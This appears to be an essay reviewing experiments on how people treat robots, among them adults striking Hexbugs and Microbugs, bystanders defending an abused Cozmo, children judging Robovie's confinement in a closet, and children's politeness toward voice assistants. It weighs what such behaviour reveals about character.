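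The robot was a Microbug, a cheap crawling machine that drives towards light. The researchers made it seem clever or stupid by adjusting its two light sensors. With both at full sensitivity, it followed a flashlight easily. They first tried to make a stupid version by setting one sensor to medium, but sixteen students who tried one version or the other rated the two about equally intelligent. For the main experiment they turned one sensor down to its minimum, which made the robot drive around more or less at random. Students rated this version's intelligence 2.5 on a seven-point scale and the clever version's 3.6, so they did not find even the clever one very intelligent.

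Twenty-five design students each played with one Microbug for three minutes. They had been told that the study was testing genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection. For every student, a laptop then reported that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter handed over a hammer and told the student to kill the robot at once, before it could pass on its genes. If the student hesitated, the experimenter said that killing it was absolutely necessary for the study, and gave up only after three refusals in a row. The robot counted as dead when it stopped moving and its lights went out.

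Bartneck and Hu measured destruction by counting the hammer blows and the broken pieces, and by grading the damage on five levels from scratches to near-total ruin. The stupid robots took 9.6 blows on average and the clever ones 3.4, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). The number of blows varied widely among students with a stupid robot, so a few who struck many times probably raised that average. The two versions differed less clearly on the other measures. Stupid robots broke into 6.9 pieces on average and clever ones into 4.9, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Eight of the eleven stupid robots and nine of the fourteen clever ones ended up in the two worst grades of damage.

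More blows do not necessarily mean more cruelty. Students had to keep hitting the robot until it was dead, so someone who tapped it reluctantly would need more blows than someone who struck it hard once. Bartneck and Hu saw both patterns on video and suggested a single heavy blow could be a mercy killing. Skill also mattered. On average, women hit the robots more often than men, though not significantly, and broke them into fewer pieces, and the researchers thought the women had less practice with a hammer. The cover story may also have affected the result, since "not intelligent enough" was plausible for a robot that wandered about but doubtful for one that had just followed the light.

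Hesitation time might have been more informative, but the researchers could not measure it because a camera fault left two thirds of the recordings without sound. The comments they did hear suggest reluctance. One student said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy," and another called the task inhumane. Almost everyone in the few usable recordings giggled or laughed while destroying the robot. Bartneck and Hu compare this with one of Milgram's volunteers, who said he had tried to stifle laughter because the situation was impossible. They may be right that the laughter relieved pressure, but being asked to smash a toy-like beetle to protect the next generation of algorithms is also funny.

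### Bystanders who step in

In all these experiments an authority told people to harm a robot. Other researchers have had an actor harm a robot while the participant looked on, with no instructions about whether to help it. For *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (2018), Tan, Vázquez and colleagues seated 48 people, one at a time, beside a young man posing as another participant. The two took turns at a memory game for learning Braille on a tablet while Cozmo, a small toy robot with an expressive face, watched from behind it. The experimenter left the room so that her authority would not inhibit the participant. Whenever the man made a mistake he abused Cozmo, at first with insults and later by shaking it and knocking it over.

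Forty-five of the 48 participants set Cozmo upright again, 38 of them in front of the man and seven after he had gone. Those who did it in front of the man took about seven seconds on average. Twenty-seven people verbally discouraged the man, for instance by asking why he was so angry, but nobody explicitly told him to stop.

Participants gave many reasons for helping. They said they felt bad for the robot in eighteen answers, and that its treatment did not seem right in eleven. They said they wanted the robot to work in fourteen, mentioned the good of the experiment in ten, and said they did not want to see the robot broken in nine. One of those nine was from a participant who did "not have robot repair money". People may therefore set a robot upright out of kindness, tidiness or prudence.

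The reasons for not intervening were just as mixed. Five of the 21 people who said they had not intervened thought it was not their place, and one of them wrote that how someone treats an object is their own business. Three did not want to correct a stranger. Somebody who cares a good deal about robots could have these ordinary scruples about other people. Participants also disagreed about what counted as intervening. Nine of those 21 had made a comment that discouraged the abuse, and nineteen had righted the robot.

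Tan and colleagues also varied Cozmo's response to the abuse. It ignored the man, reacted with sadness and anger, or looked sad and then shut down for fifteen seconds. People reported more distress when it shut down than when it reacted emotionally, but they were not significantly more likely to step in. The researchers suggest that an angry Cozmo may have looked able to defend itself, and participants called its noises annoying in five answers.

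In *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment* (2020), Mocz, Salomons and colleagues at Yale University tested whether other robots could prompt people to help a mistreated robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes the procedure. A participant, an actor and three Cozmo robots built structures from wooden blocks. One Cozmo kept making mistakes, and the actor called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and threw it across the table. After each attack the robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds. For some participants the other two Cozmos did nothing, and for others they turned towards the victim with sad expressions.

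Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. According to Yale Daily News, some told the actor to stop, which nobody had done in the earlier experiment. Yet participants who saw sad robots did not report more empathy for the victim than the others did, or think it was treated worse. The researchers told IEEE Spectrum that people may have felt empathy without noticing it, that the sad robots may have made the actor seem an outsider to the group, or that two indifferent robots may have set a norm of doing nothing. A simpler explanation is that the actor practically invited an objection by remarking that the other robots "looked sad for him".

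The setting could also lead people to mistreat a robot. In a pilot version, the clumsy Cozmo wrecked a structure that the participant and the actor had built, and one participant mildly mistreated a robot after watching the actor do so. The researchers then made Cozmo's mistakes less serious.

Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Robots Be Bullied?* that most people described bullying as wrong whether the victim was a robot or a human, but were less willing to step in for the robot.

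### What compliance says about character

All twenty people with the Lego robot gave the maximum shock, so their compliance cannot show which of them were kind. Compliance would reveal little even if some people refused. The highest refusal rate compatible with the Lego result is 17 per cent, or 17 people in a group of a hundred. If fifty of the hundred are kind and every refuser is kind, which is the assumption most favourable to the view that treatment of machines reveals character, then 33 of the 83 people who comply are kind. Learning that someone complied therefore lowers the probability that they are kind only from 50 per cent to about 40. Refusal would be much better evidence on these assumptions.

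Milgram's volunteers varied more in their choices, so those choices could in principle reveal more about them. But the proportion who gave the maximum shock ranged from one in 40 to 37 in 40 as Milgram changed the arrangements, and differences in the volunteers' cruelty could hardly explain so wide a range. Philosophers known as situationists, who hold that circumstances predict behaviour better than character does, rely on results like these. However, the arrangements alone cannot explain why some people stopped and others did not within a single version.

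Distress might distinguish people better than compliance does. Aristotle judged character by the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act, and people who did the same thing in these experiments seem to have felt differently about it. Participants who could see the virtual woman waited between 8 and 78 seconds after she fell silent.

But nobody has shown that the people who waited longest were the gentlest with others. A racing heart can come from pity, but also from the strain of disappointing an experimenter or a dislike of screaming, which a selfish person may feel as strongly as a kind one. Even sincere distress may not lead to action. Tan and colleagues found more distress without more intervention, while the Yale researchers found that people intervened more without reporting more empathy. A participant who feels terrible and still gives every shock has perhaps shown sensitivity, but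 not the courage to act on it.

Tan and colleagues came closest to the necessary comparison, because they gave everyone a short personality questionnaire before the games began. It included a scale for agreeableness, which covers how sympathetic and warm people consider themselves. When Cozmo did not react to the players' answers, more agreeable people attributed more human-like emotion to it. The researchers do not report that agreeable people were more likely to help, and 45 of the 48 participants set the robot upright, so there was almost no variation in helping for any trait to explain. It would be more useful to compare the personalities of the 27 who spoke up with those of the 21 who did not.

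Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University in the Netherlands let participants choose between shaking a robot and doing a boring task. According to International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds*, most had no problem shaking a silent robot but chose the boring task once it made pitiful sounds. Because the sounds evidently had a strong effect on people in general, a researcher studying character would have to look at the exceptions, people who spared the silent robot or kept shaking the whimpering one.

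## How a name, a story or a humanlike shape changes what people will do

The researchers who asked people to switch off Nao measured attitudes to robots but not compassion. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) measured people's compassion and varied what they read about a robot before having to hit it. Their experiment can therefore show whether a story changes how people treat a machine and whether it affects compassionate people more than others.

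### Frank and the mallet

Darling and her colleagues at MIT recruited 101 people through university mailing lists for a study using the Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that looks and moves like an insect. The participants knew that the study concerned people and robots, but not that they would have to hit one. Each watched a Hexbug in a small enclosure, where it either ran around or lay still. The experimenter then moved it onto a board, where a hidden magnet held it in place, handed the participant a mallet and ordered them to hit the robot.

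About a third of the participants read nothing before the order. Another third read that the toy was called Frank, was friendly but easily distracted, liked the colour red and had played with some other bugs the week before. The experimenter then told them to strike "Frank". The rest read about an unnamed "object" that had been around the laboratory for a few months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups of 16 to 18, one for each combination of the two kinds of movement and three kinds of introduction.

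The researchers measured hesitation as the time between the order to strike and the blow. If someone refused to strike, they recorded a time one second longer than the longest measured wait. This invented figure affects the published averages but not the statistical tests, which used only the ranking of people's times. The researchers do not report how many people refused.

People who had read nothing waited 3.5 seconds on average, those who had read about Frank 5.4 seconds, and those who had read about the unnamed object 6.1 seconds. The waits after the two stories did not differ significantly, so a name was not necessary for the longer wait. The difference between each story and no story was only narrowly significant, with p-values just under 0.05 on one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests, which allow for a difference either way,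 would have given about 0.09.

Darling and colleagues also expected people to wait longer before striking a toy that ran around than one that lay still, but movement made no significant difference overall. Judging by the average waits, the stories mattered mainly when the toy was still.

| | Read a story | Read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hexbug lay still | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |
| Hexbug ran around | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |

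The difference in the top row is the strongest result for the stories (p < 0.004), and it remains significant after correction for the four comparisons the researchers made. The researchers suggest, without having tested either idea, that people who dislike insects may have reacted differently to a scuttling toy, or that its simple movements may have disappointed people whom the story had led to expect more.

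It is also unclear whether the life histories in the stories held people back or whether reading any text would have done the same, because the comparison group read nothing. A paragraph about the toy's battery and motor would have made a fairer comparison. The odd behaviour of the unnamed object may also have made people curious or wary.

### The people a story affects

After the blow, participants filled in three scales from the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a standard questionnaire on empathy. The empathic concern scale measures a tendency to feel compassion for others, the fantasy scale how readily someone identifies with characters in films and novels, and the personal distress scale how uneasy someone feels on seeing others in trouble. The researchers split the participants into a higher and a lower half on each scale. The half with more empathic concern waited 6.4 seconds on average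 before striking, and the other half 3.6 seconds (p < 0.005). Waiting times did not differ significantly between the halves on the other two scales.

In the iCat experiment, people may have hesitated because a clever robot looked expensive. Price alone would not explain why more compassionate people waited longer than others with the Hexbug. Price may still have played a part, since people who care about others may also take more care of other people's property.

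Darling and colleagues then asked whether the story mattered more to compassionate people. Looking only at the toys that lay still, they calculated the correlation between empathic concern and hesitation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect positive relation. It was 0.37 among people who had read a story and −0.12, close to no relation, among those who had read nothing. A test of whether the relation between empathic concern and hesitation depended on the story gave p < 0.044.

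If this result is right, the framing and revealing readings are each incomplete without the other. Suppose a gentle person and a callous one are each given a mallet and a motionless plastic toy. Without a story, both hit it within three seconds, and an observer learns nothing about either person. If they first read a story about Frank, the gentle person pauses and the callous one does not. The story causes the pause, as the framing reading predicts, and the pause distinguishes the two people, as the revealing reading predicts.

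In an interview with Lalji (2015), published as *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, Darling described the finding more strongly than the paper supports. She said that people with strong empathic tendencies "responded hugely to the framing" and did not much care about the toy when it was just an object. Even among people who had read a story, empathic concern had a correlation of 0.37 with hesitation, so it accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation (0.37 squared). The researchers also chose to analyse the motionless toys because the stories had made the most difference there, which raises the chance of a false positive.

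This analysis also had a small sample: the published statistics imply about 51 people, of whom about seventeen had read no story. With seventeen people, a correlation of −0.12 has a rough 95 per cent interval of −0.6 to 0.4, so the true correlations with and without a story could be the same.

Another weakness is that participants filled in the questionnaire after being asked to hit the toy. The researchers assumed this would not change their answers about lasting traits, but someone who has just hesitated to hit Frank may well describe herself as more tender-hearted than she would have an hour earlier. If stories made people hesitate and hesitating changed their answers, the same pattern could appear without any difference in character. Giving the questionnaire a week earlier would remove this problem. Even then, the scale would record how compassionate people say they are, which may differ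 from how they treat others.

### Hurting a toy dinosaur

Before the Hexbug experiment, Darling ran a workshop at the LIFT conference with a more appealing robot, a toy dinosaur called Pleo. According to Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), participants spent time bonding with the Pleos before Darling asked them to torture and "kill" the robots. They found this surprisingly difficult, and only one Pleo was killed.

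The workshop is anecdotal evidence, with no measurements or comparison group. The participants could also see one another, so one person's reluctance may have spread. Robohub's account suggests that they held back because they had bonded with the robots, but only a comparison with people who had not met a Pleo could show this.

In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) at the University of Duisburg-Essen compared volunteers who had spent ten minutes with a Pleo robot with volunteers who had never seen one. Both groups then watched one video of a person treating a Pleo kindly and another of a person torturing it. According to Digital Trends, the torture included strangling the robot with a rope and putting a plastic bag over its head. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that there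 were forty volunteers, and that the robot purred and babbled when the person was affectionate and cried and choked when the person was cruel.

The researchers measured bodily arousal, partly through skin conductance, and asked people how they felt. Arousal was higher during the torture video. Afterwards, people reported more negative and fewer positive feelings, and expressed concern for the robot. Having met a Pleo made no difference.

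That last result counts against the idea that bonding explains people's behavior in the workshop, but not decisively. If the researchers divided forty people evenly, each group had only twenty, too few to detect a modest effect. Ten minutes may be too short to form an attachment, and feeling upset at a video is different from refusing to pick up a weapon. Choking noises are also unpleasant, whoever or whatever makes them. In a later study, the researchers showed people videos of someone tormenting or coddling a human, a small green robot or a green box. The box helps separate sympathy for a victim from dislike of watching violence. Scientific American reports that viewers responded emotionally to the treatment of the robot.

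Darling and colleagues note that reactions to the Pleo videos were related to people's fantasy scores, while hesitation over the Hexbug in their own experiment was related to empathic concern. They suggest that people may respond to a robot on a screen partly as they do to a character in a film, and respond differently to a robot on the table. Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, also found that people may empathise more with a physical robot than with a simulated one. The contrast between the two kinds of empathy is less secure, because people with high fantasy scores also waited longer in the Hexbug experiment (5.6 seconds against 4.3), although the difference was not significant.

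### Robots that look more or less human

Researchers have also used videos to test whether a robot's shape changes how people react to seeing it attacked. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 people, recruited online, to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot so that it kept falling over. In the third, people struck, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot made by Unitree. The "uncanny valley" is the hypothesis that machines become unsettling when they look almost but not quite human. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether people would feel less sympathy for an unsettling robot when it was attacked.

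Viewers found the two-legged robot the eeriest, yet they reported about as much anger over it as over the humanoid. Average anger scores were 4.2 for the two-legged robot, 4.1 for the humanoid and 3.0 for the spider. Software that analysed viewers' faces through their webcams counted an average of 0.42 brief angry expressions per viewer in the group who watched the two-legged robot, compared with 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the spider. Yang and colleagues suggest that the two-legged robot fitted neither the familiar pattern of cruelty to people nor that of cruelty to animals, so viewers had to work harder to judge what they saw.

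That explanation may not be needed. In a group of about 67 people, an average of 0.42 is fewer than thirty fleeting expressions, so a few expressive viewers could have produced much of the difference. The viewers also rated the two-legged robot and the humanoid as about equally humanlike, so the experiment did not clearly have distinct middle and high levels of human likeness. The paper describes the Unitree robot as "fully humanoid" in one place and animal-like and four-legged in another.

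A more serious problem is that the videos differed in what people did as well as in what the robot looked like. Breaking legs off a spider robot can look like an engineering test, and some viewers thought the people wanted to see whether it would adapt to shorter legs. Taunting is harder to explain innocently. Viewers of the two more humanlike robots often condemned the attackers' character, but they may have been responding to the behaviour rather than to the robot's shape. Yang and colleagues also call these reactions "protective responses", but they measured anger and guilt and gave viewers no chance to protect the robot. The Cozmo experiments showed that people who feel more distress do not necessarily help more.

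Another experiment kept more of the situation constant. Naggita's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, includes a study first published with three co-workers in 2022. They showed 332 American parents a video of a young actress playing an animal quiz with a Nao robot, an Amazon Echo Dot smart speaker or a tablet. After four wrong answers, she either gave up quietly or abused the device by swearing at it, shaking or slamming it, or both. The parents imagined their own child behaving the same way and answered questions about it.

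The researchers predicted the most concern for the robot, less for the speaker and least for the tablet. The parents' answers, averaged over the aggressive and quiet videos, did not follow that order.

| Device | Rated humanlike (1–5) | Sympathy for device (1–7) | Parents who thought it mistreated | Concern about the child (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nao robot | 2.54 | 4.04 | 42% | 3.69 |
| Smart speaker | 2.80 | 3.73 | 52% | 3.73 |
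| Tablet | 2.16 | 3.07 | 33% | 3.37 |

The speaker, a small disc with no face, had a higher score for mistreatment than any other device, including the robot. Only the gap between the speaker and the tablet was significant, so the gap between the speaker and the robot could be chance. The actress's behaviour mattered far more than the type of device. Of the parents who saw her act aggressively, 72 per cent thought that she had mistreated the device, compared with 12 per cent of those who saw her give up quietly. When she gave up, parents felt significantly more sympathy for the robot than for the tablet, but when she was aggressive, their sympathy did not differ significantly between any two devices.

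The robot did not stand out partly because the parents did not see it as more human than the speaker. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, 2026) treats humanlikeness as a property of the machine and anthropomorphism as something the perceiver does, influenced partly by framing and personal traits. Nao has a head, arms and legs, but the speaker has a fluent voice that many American families hear every day. Naggita suggests that this familiarity may explain the similar ratings.

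Parents' concern was also largely about the child. Of the 214 concerned parents, 29 per cent mentioned a lack of patience or perseverance and 24 per cent a lack of emotional control, both of which a child can show with any device. The study is limited because the actress was an adult, the parents only imagined their child in her place, and she shook the robot but slammed the other two devices.

### When designers can raise or lower concern

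These experiments do not show that designers can precisely control how much people care about a machine. Stories made people slower to strike a motionless toy, but making the toy move did not, and neither ten minutes with a Pleo nor Nao's humanlike body had the expected effect. Yang and colleagues advise designers to give humanlike features to robots that are likely to be abused, such as those in public places. Their results support choosing a two-legged body over a spider's, but abuse of the humanoid drew no more anger than abuse of the two-legged machine.

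Signs of pain seem to have a stronger effect. In Marieke Wieringa's experiments, participants chose a boring task over shaking a whimpering robot. The robot showed pain only through whining sounds, sad eyes and trembling arms. Wieringa told heise online's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?* that people feel guiltier about treating a robot badly if it can pretend to feel emotional pain.

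The way a machine is presented can influence how much concern people feel for it, even if only imprecisely, and this matters when judging their character. If one man kicks a boxy delivery robot and another steps around a robot with a name and a sad face, their conduct does not show that the second man is kinder. To compare them, we would need to see how both treat the same machine, and it would have to be one that some people would hit and others would not. No presentation is neutral, including calling a Hexbug an "object". A fair judgement of someone's character would draw on how they treat several machines, including some that invite no sympathy.

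Whether designers should encourage people to care about a robot depends on what it is for. Darling and colleagues suggest that stories could help people accept robots and relate to them emotionally. Rosenthal-von der Pütten told TechNewsWorld that if people react similarly to robots and humans, we might become more careful about using robots, or we might exploit the similarity where people have to deal with them, as in rehabilitation. But an engineer might want soldiers to feel as little as possible for a bomb-disposal robot, because a soldier who hesitates to risk it may be hurt. Darling's *'Who's Johnny?'* (2015) therefore treats names and stories for robots as a question for policy as well as design. Policymakers could regulate how companies build robots or inform the people who use them. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) argues that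 they are left unsure how to respond when people's tendency to see robots as humanlike is confused with the design of humanlike robots.

If stories do work mainly on people with high empathic concern, a company that uses stories to influence behaviour will influence compassionate people most. Consider a toy that whimpers until its owner buys an accessory. A kind owner buys it, while a callous one puts the toy in a drawer. The kind owner has shown a good disposition, which the company has exploited by inventing a need.

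If the way people treat machines shapes their character, making them more concerned for a robot could also do harm. A robot that whimpers will probably be hit less than a silent one, but anyone who keeps hitting it must ignore a sign of pain each time, which is closer to what cruelty to a person requires. A designer who wants to protect the robot has good reason to make it whimper, but one who worries about the character of the few people who would hit it anyway might prefer it to stay silent. The experiments with Hexbugs and videos can't settle which worry is greater, because each Hexbug participant had to strike once and the viewers struck nothing.

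## Children who defend robots, attack them, or order them about

Most participants in the experiments so far were adults, and many were students. Aristotle thought the habits people form in youth matter most, so if the way people treat machines shapes their character, the effect should be easiest to find in children. Children may also believe more readily than adults that a robot has feelings.

### Robovie and the closet

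In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had ninety children watch an adult shut a protesting robot in a closet, then asked them whether this was all right. The researchers wanted to know whether children would see this as more like putting away a broom, which nobody minds, or more like shutting a person in a closet, which nearly everybody would object to. According to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, the sessions took place in Seattle in 2007, and the idea came from a film scene that members of the laboratory had watched together.

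The children were aged nine, twelve and fifteen, with fifteen boys and fifteen girls at each age. Each child spent about fifteen minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot from a Japanese research institute. A hidden operator controlled the robot. Robovie shook hands, talked about coral at an aquarium, asked the child to move a ball out of its way and played the guessing game I Spy. When it asked for a hug, 94 per cent of the children hugged it.

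Robovie also complimented the children on their "orange" shoes, which were not orange. Fifty-eight per cent did not correct the mistake. Some later said they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward, and one said he had not wanted to embarrass a robot he had only just met. Adults in Reeves and Nass's politeness experiment, by contrast, denied having been polite to a computer.

During the second round of I Spy, another experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet because "we aren't in need of you anymore". Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. She replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that it did matter and that she had hurt its feelings. At the closet door, Robovie said it was scared of the dark and would be alone, and she put it inside.

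The first experimenter then interviewed the child for fifty minutes. Sixty per cent of the children said Robovie had feelings, and 88 per cent agreed with it that stopping its turn was unfair. Fifty-four per cent said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet. Ninety-eight per cent said the same about a person in a similar situation, and none said it about a broom. Yet only 14 per cent said a person could not own Robovie, and 11 per cent said a person could not sell it. Many of the children seem to have seen Robovie as something like a pet, which its owner may buy and sell but ought not to frighten.

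Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test to separate moral objections from dislike. To pass, a child had to say that the act was wrong, that it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and that it was wrong because it was unfair or harmful. Thirty-one per cent of the children passed when judging the treatment of Robovie, and 74 per cent when judging the treatment of a person.

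Robovie's protest probably influenced these answers. The robot had complained of unfairness in front of the child, and 35 per cent of the justifications that children gave on its behalf concerned fairness, compared with 10 per cent of those they gave on behalf of a person. No child saw Robovie go into the closet without protesting, so the experiment can't show how many would have objected if the robot hadn't said it was frightened. Most children also believed the protest was Robovie's own. When the interviewer mentioned another child's suspicion that someone at a computer was controlling the robot, 81 per cent disagreed.

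The psychologist Herbert Clark has argued that people who treat robots socially are joining in a kind of play, much as theatregoers care about King Lear without trying to warn the actor. Kahn and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the children mostly kept to their views through a long interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them. They also cite an experiment by Rachel Severson, a co-author, who asked seven- and ten-year-olds whether they had to pretend that a Pleo, the toy dinosaur, could feel. The children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog but not about the Pleo.

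The children's interview answers are easier to interpret than their behaviour in the room. More than half thought the treatment of Robovie was wrong, but the researchers recorded replies to the scene from at most four of the ninety, including exclamations such as "Woah!" One child encouraged Robovie to make its guess in the time it had left. The silence does not show that the children were insincere, since the quarrel was between a robot and an adult in charge, and few nine-year-olds would interrupt an adult they didn't know on anyone's behalf. The study is therefore evidence about children's judgements, but it provides little evidence about whether they would defend a robot.

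### Younger and older children

Fifteen-year-olds were less concerned about Robovie than the younger children were.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Not all right to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| Not all right to stop its turn in the game | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| A person cannot own it | 13% | 20% | 10% |
| It should be paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% |
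| It should be allowed to vote for president | 53% | 27% | 20% |

The fifteen-year-olds showed less moral concern than the younger children, averaging 5.6 against 8.6 on a scale from 0 to 14. Twelve-year-olds objected to the closet and the interrupted game more often than nine-year-olds did, but the evidence for a difference between these two groups is weaker. With thirty children at each age, the gap between 57 and 70 per cent is only four children, and Kahn and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups on their overall scales.

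The teenagers' answers about the robot do not show that they were less kind than the younger children. Across all three ages, 98 per cent of the children objected to shutting a person in the closet, so at most two or three of the ninety did not, and the fifteen-year-olds must have been nearly unanimous. They differed from the younger children over the robot, and fewer of them thought that it had feelings. To judge a teenager's compassion from his opinion of Robovie, one would first need to know what he thought Robovie was.

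When children were asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 per cent said yes, 48 per cent said no, and the rest would not choose. One child called it "half living, half not". The researchers suggest that such robots may come to form a new category, neither person nor thing. These children, in 2007, had grown up without Siri or Alexa, and children who have talked to machines since they were small might answer differently.

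To see whether the children's concern depended on human interests, the interviewer described aliens who land on an Earth with no people, only robots like Robovie. Seventy-nine per cent of the children said that the aliens should not crush Robovie for recycling, and 63 per cent that they should not sell it. Only 11 per cent said that a person could not sell Robovie, but for that question the children were asked whether a person can sell it, which a child might take as a question about what the law allows. For the aliens, they were asked whether selling it was all right. The aliens had also taken the robot, so some children may have been objecting to theft.

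### Attacks in a shopping mall

Children treated Robovie more roughly in Osaka. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, researchers including Takayuki Kanda, who had also worked on the closet study, sent a remotely operated Robovie 2 on patrol through a shopping complex there. When someone blocked the robot's path, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it moved off in the opposite direction. Some children blocked it on purpose, and a few went on to punch, kick or shake it. One child called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle.

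Dražen Brščić, Kanda and two co-workers used these observations to build a statistical model of when children attack, and found that attacks happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. The robot then estimated its risk of being attacked from how long the encounter had lasted, how crowded the place was, and whether the people around it were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. If the risk was high, it moved towards a busier area or a taller person. In trials in the mall, this reduced the abuse.

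The robot's success supports the framing reading, because it made attacks rarer using a few facts about the setting and no information about any child's temperament. Still, most settings leave some room for character, and a model that predicts when attacks will happen does not explain why one child in an unsupervised group kicks the robot while another watches. It is also unclear why adults made a difference. The children may have known that hurting the robot was wrong, or they may only have expected to get in trouble for damaging somebody's property.

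In a second study, Tatsuya Nomura, Kanda and their colleagues obtained usable interviews over thirteen days with 23 children, aged five to nine, who had seriously abused the robot. Most said they were curious about how it would react or enjoyed abusing it. Seventeen described the robot as human-like and three as machine-like. According to IEEE Spectrum, half thought their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for the robot. The researchers wrote more cautiously that these children believed the robot could perceive the abuse.

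These answers suggest that people who see a robot as human-like will not necessarily treat it better. Some of the features that win sympathy for a robot also make it more interesting to torment. A child who wants to see what happens next will get more from kicking something that reacts than from kicking a wall. IEEE Spectrum also describes a demonstration in which makers of the radio programme Radiolab asked children to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby, a talking furry toy, upside down. The children held the Barbie for a long time, quickly released the hamster, and worried that they were hurting the Furby, which protested loudly. These children had a task to do and an adult watching, whereas the children who mistreated the robot in the mall were playing in a group.

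The researchers interviewed only children who had attacked the robot, so we can't tell whether attackers were more or less likely to see it as human-like than children who had walked past it. The children were also explaining themselves to an adult, and some may have said the robot was suffering because they thought it was the right thing to say.

If a child enjoys hurting something he thinks is in pain, that is good evidence of cruelty, at least by Aristotle's test, which judges character by the pleasure a person takes in an act. But the published summaries do not report whether the children who enjoyed the abuse were the ones who thought the robot could feel it. A six-year-old who kicks a robot to find out whether it will cry may be closer to experimenting, though with poor judgment.

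A single kick may also be the last step of a longer sequence. Yamada (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, traced the stages children went through from first encountering a robot, through serious abuse, to leaving it. If a child begins by blocking a robot's path and works up to punching it, someone who sees only the punch will think the child more vicious than someone who watched from the start. Such escalation shows that one act can make the next easier within a single encounter, but this differs from the gradual formation of character, since the child may still be gentle to his sister that evening.

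### Rewarding children for saying "please"

Far more children give orders to machines than attack them. Kahn and colleagues imagined an eight-year-old whose household robot fetches his water and plays whatever game he chooses, and asked whether parents would want it to obey every command. Human playmates refuse, bargain and complain, and developmental psychologists have long held that these conflicts help a child learn fairness. The researchers asked whether a household robot should push back too, as Robovie did when it objected to the closet. They were concerned that a robot that lets a child treat it as an object might encourage him to treat people the same way, but also that a robot that claims to have feelings probably doesn't have them.

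Parents similarly suspect that voice assistants, which do what they are told without expecting thanks, teach children bad conversational habits. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) note this concern in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, and say that earlier researchers had proposed a "politeness mode" in response. Amazon and Google both introduced similar features in 2018. Amazon released a children's Echo Dot speaker with a feature called Magic Word, through which the Alexa assistant thanked children who said "please". Google added Pretty Please to its own assistant, which then answered polite requests with compliments. Both assistants still carried out blunt requests, so children who were rude missed only the praise.

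Whether such praise can make a child considerate depends on what the child learns from it. People say "please" to a waiter partly because he is a person with other things to do, which isn't true of a smart speaker. A child who says "please" to collect a compliment may drop the word when the compliments stop. On the other hand, parents also drill their children in "please" and "thank you" long before the children understand the point, and Aristotle thought that people become just by first doing just acts. But a parent can go on to explain, truthfully, why the waiter deserves some courtesy, and Amazon and Google couldn't give that reason for being polite to a speaker.

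Children also adjust their manners to the listener. Hiniker and colleagues cite earlier research in which speakers used more softening words with people of high status and more threats with people of low status, and children made their requests more or less direct depending on status. Perhaps parents should worry less that a child who barks at Alexa will bark at everybody, and more that he will learn to talk that way to people he thinks are there to serve him. Teaching him to say "please" to Alexa would address this only if it changed how he sees those people.

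### A word that children copied

Hiniker and colleagues tested whether children who learn a way of speaking to a machine also use it with a person. Twenty-two children between five and ten years old, all of whom had some experience with assistants such as Siri or Alexa, each talked to an animated character on a tablet, which a hidden researcher operated. The character told the child that it sometimes spoke very slowly, and that the child could remind it to speed up by saying "bungo", a word none of the children could have known. Then it slowed to about a fifth of normal speed. Fourteen children used the word at once, and the other eight did so after one to three reminders.

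The child next talked to a second character, then to a parent, and finally to a researcher who interviewed them. All three slowed their speech at some point, and none mentioned the word. Within a day, the parents tried again at home and emailed the researchers about what happened.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character on the tablet | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
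| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

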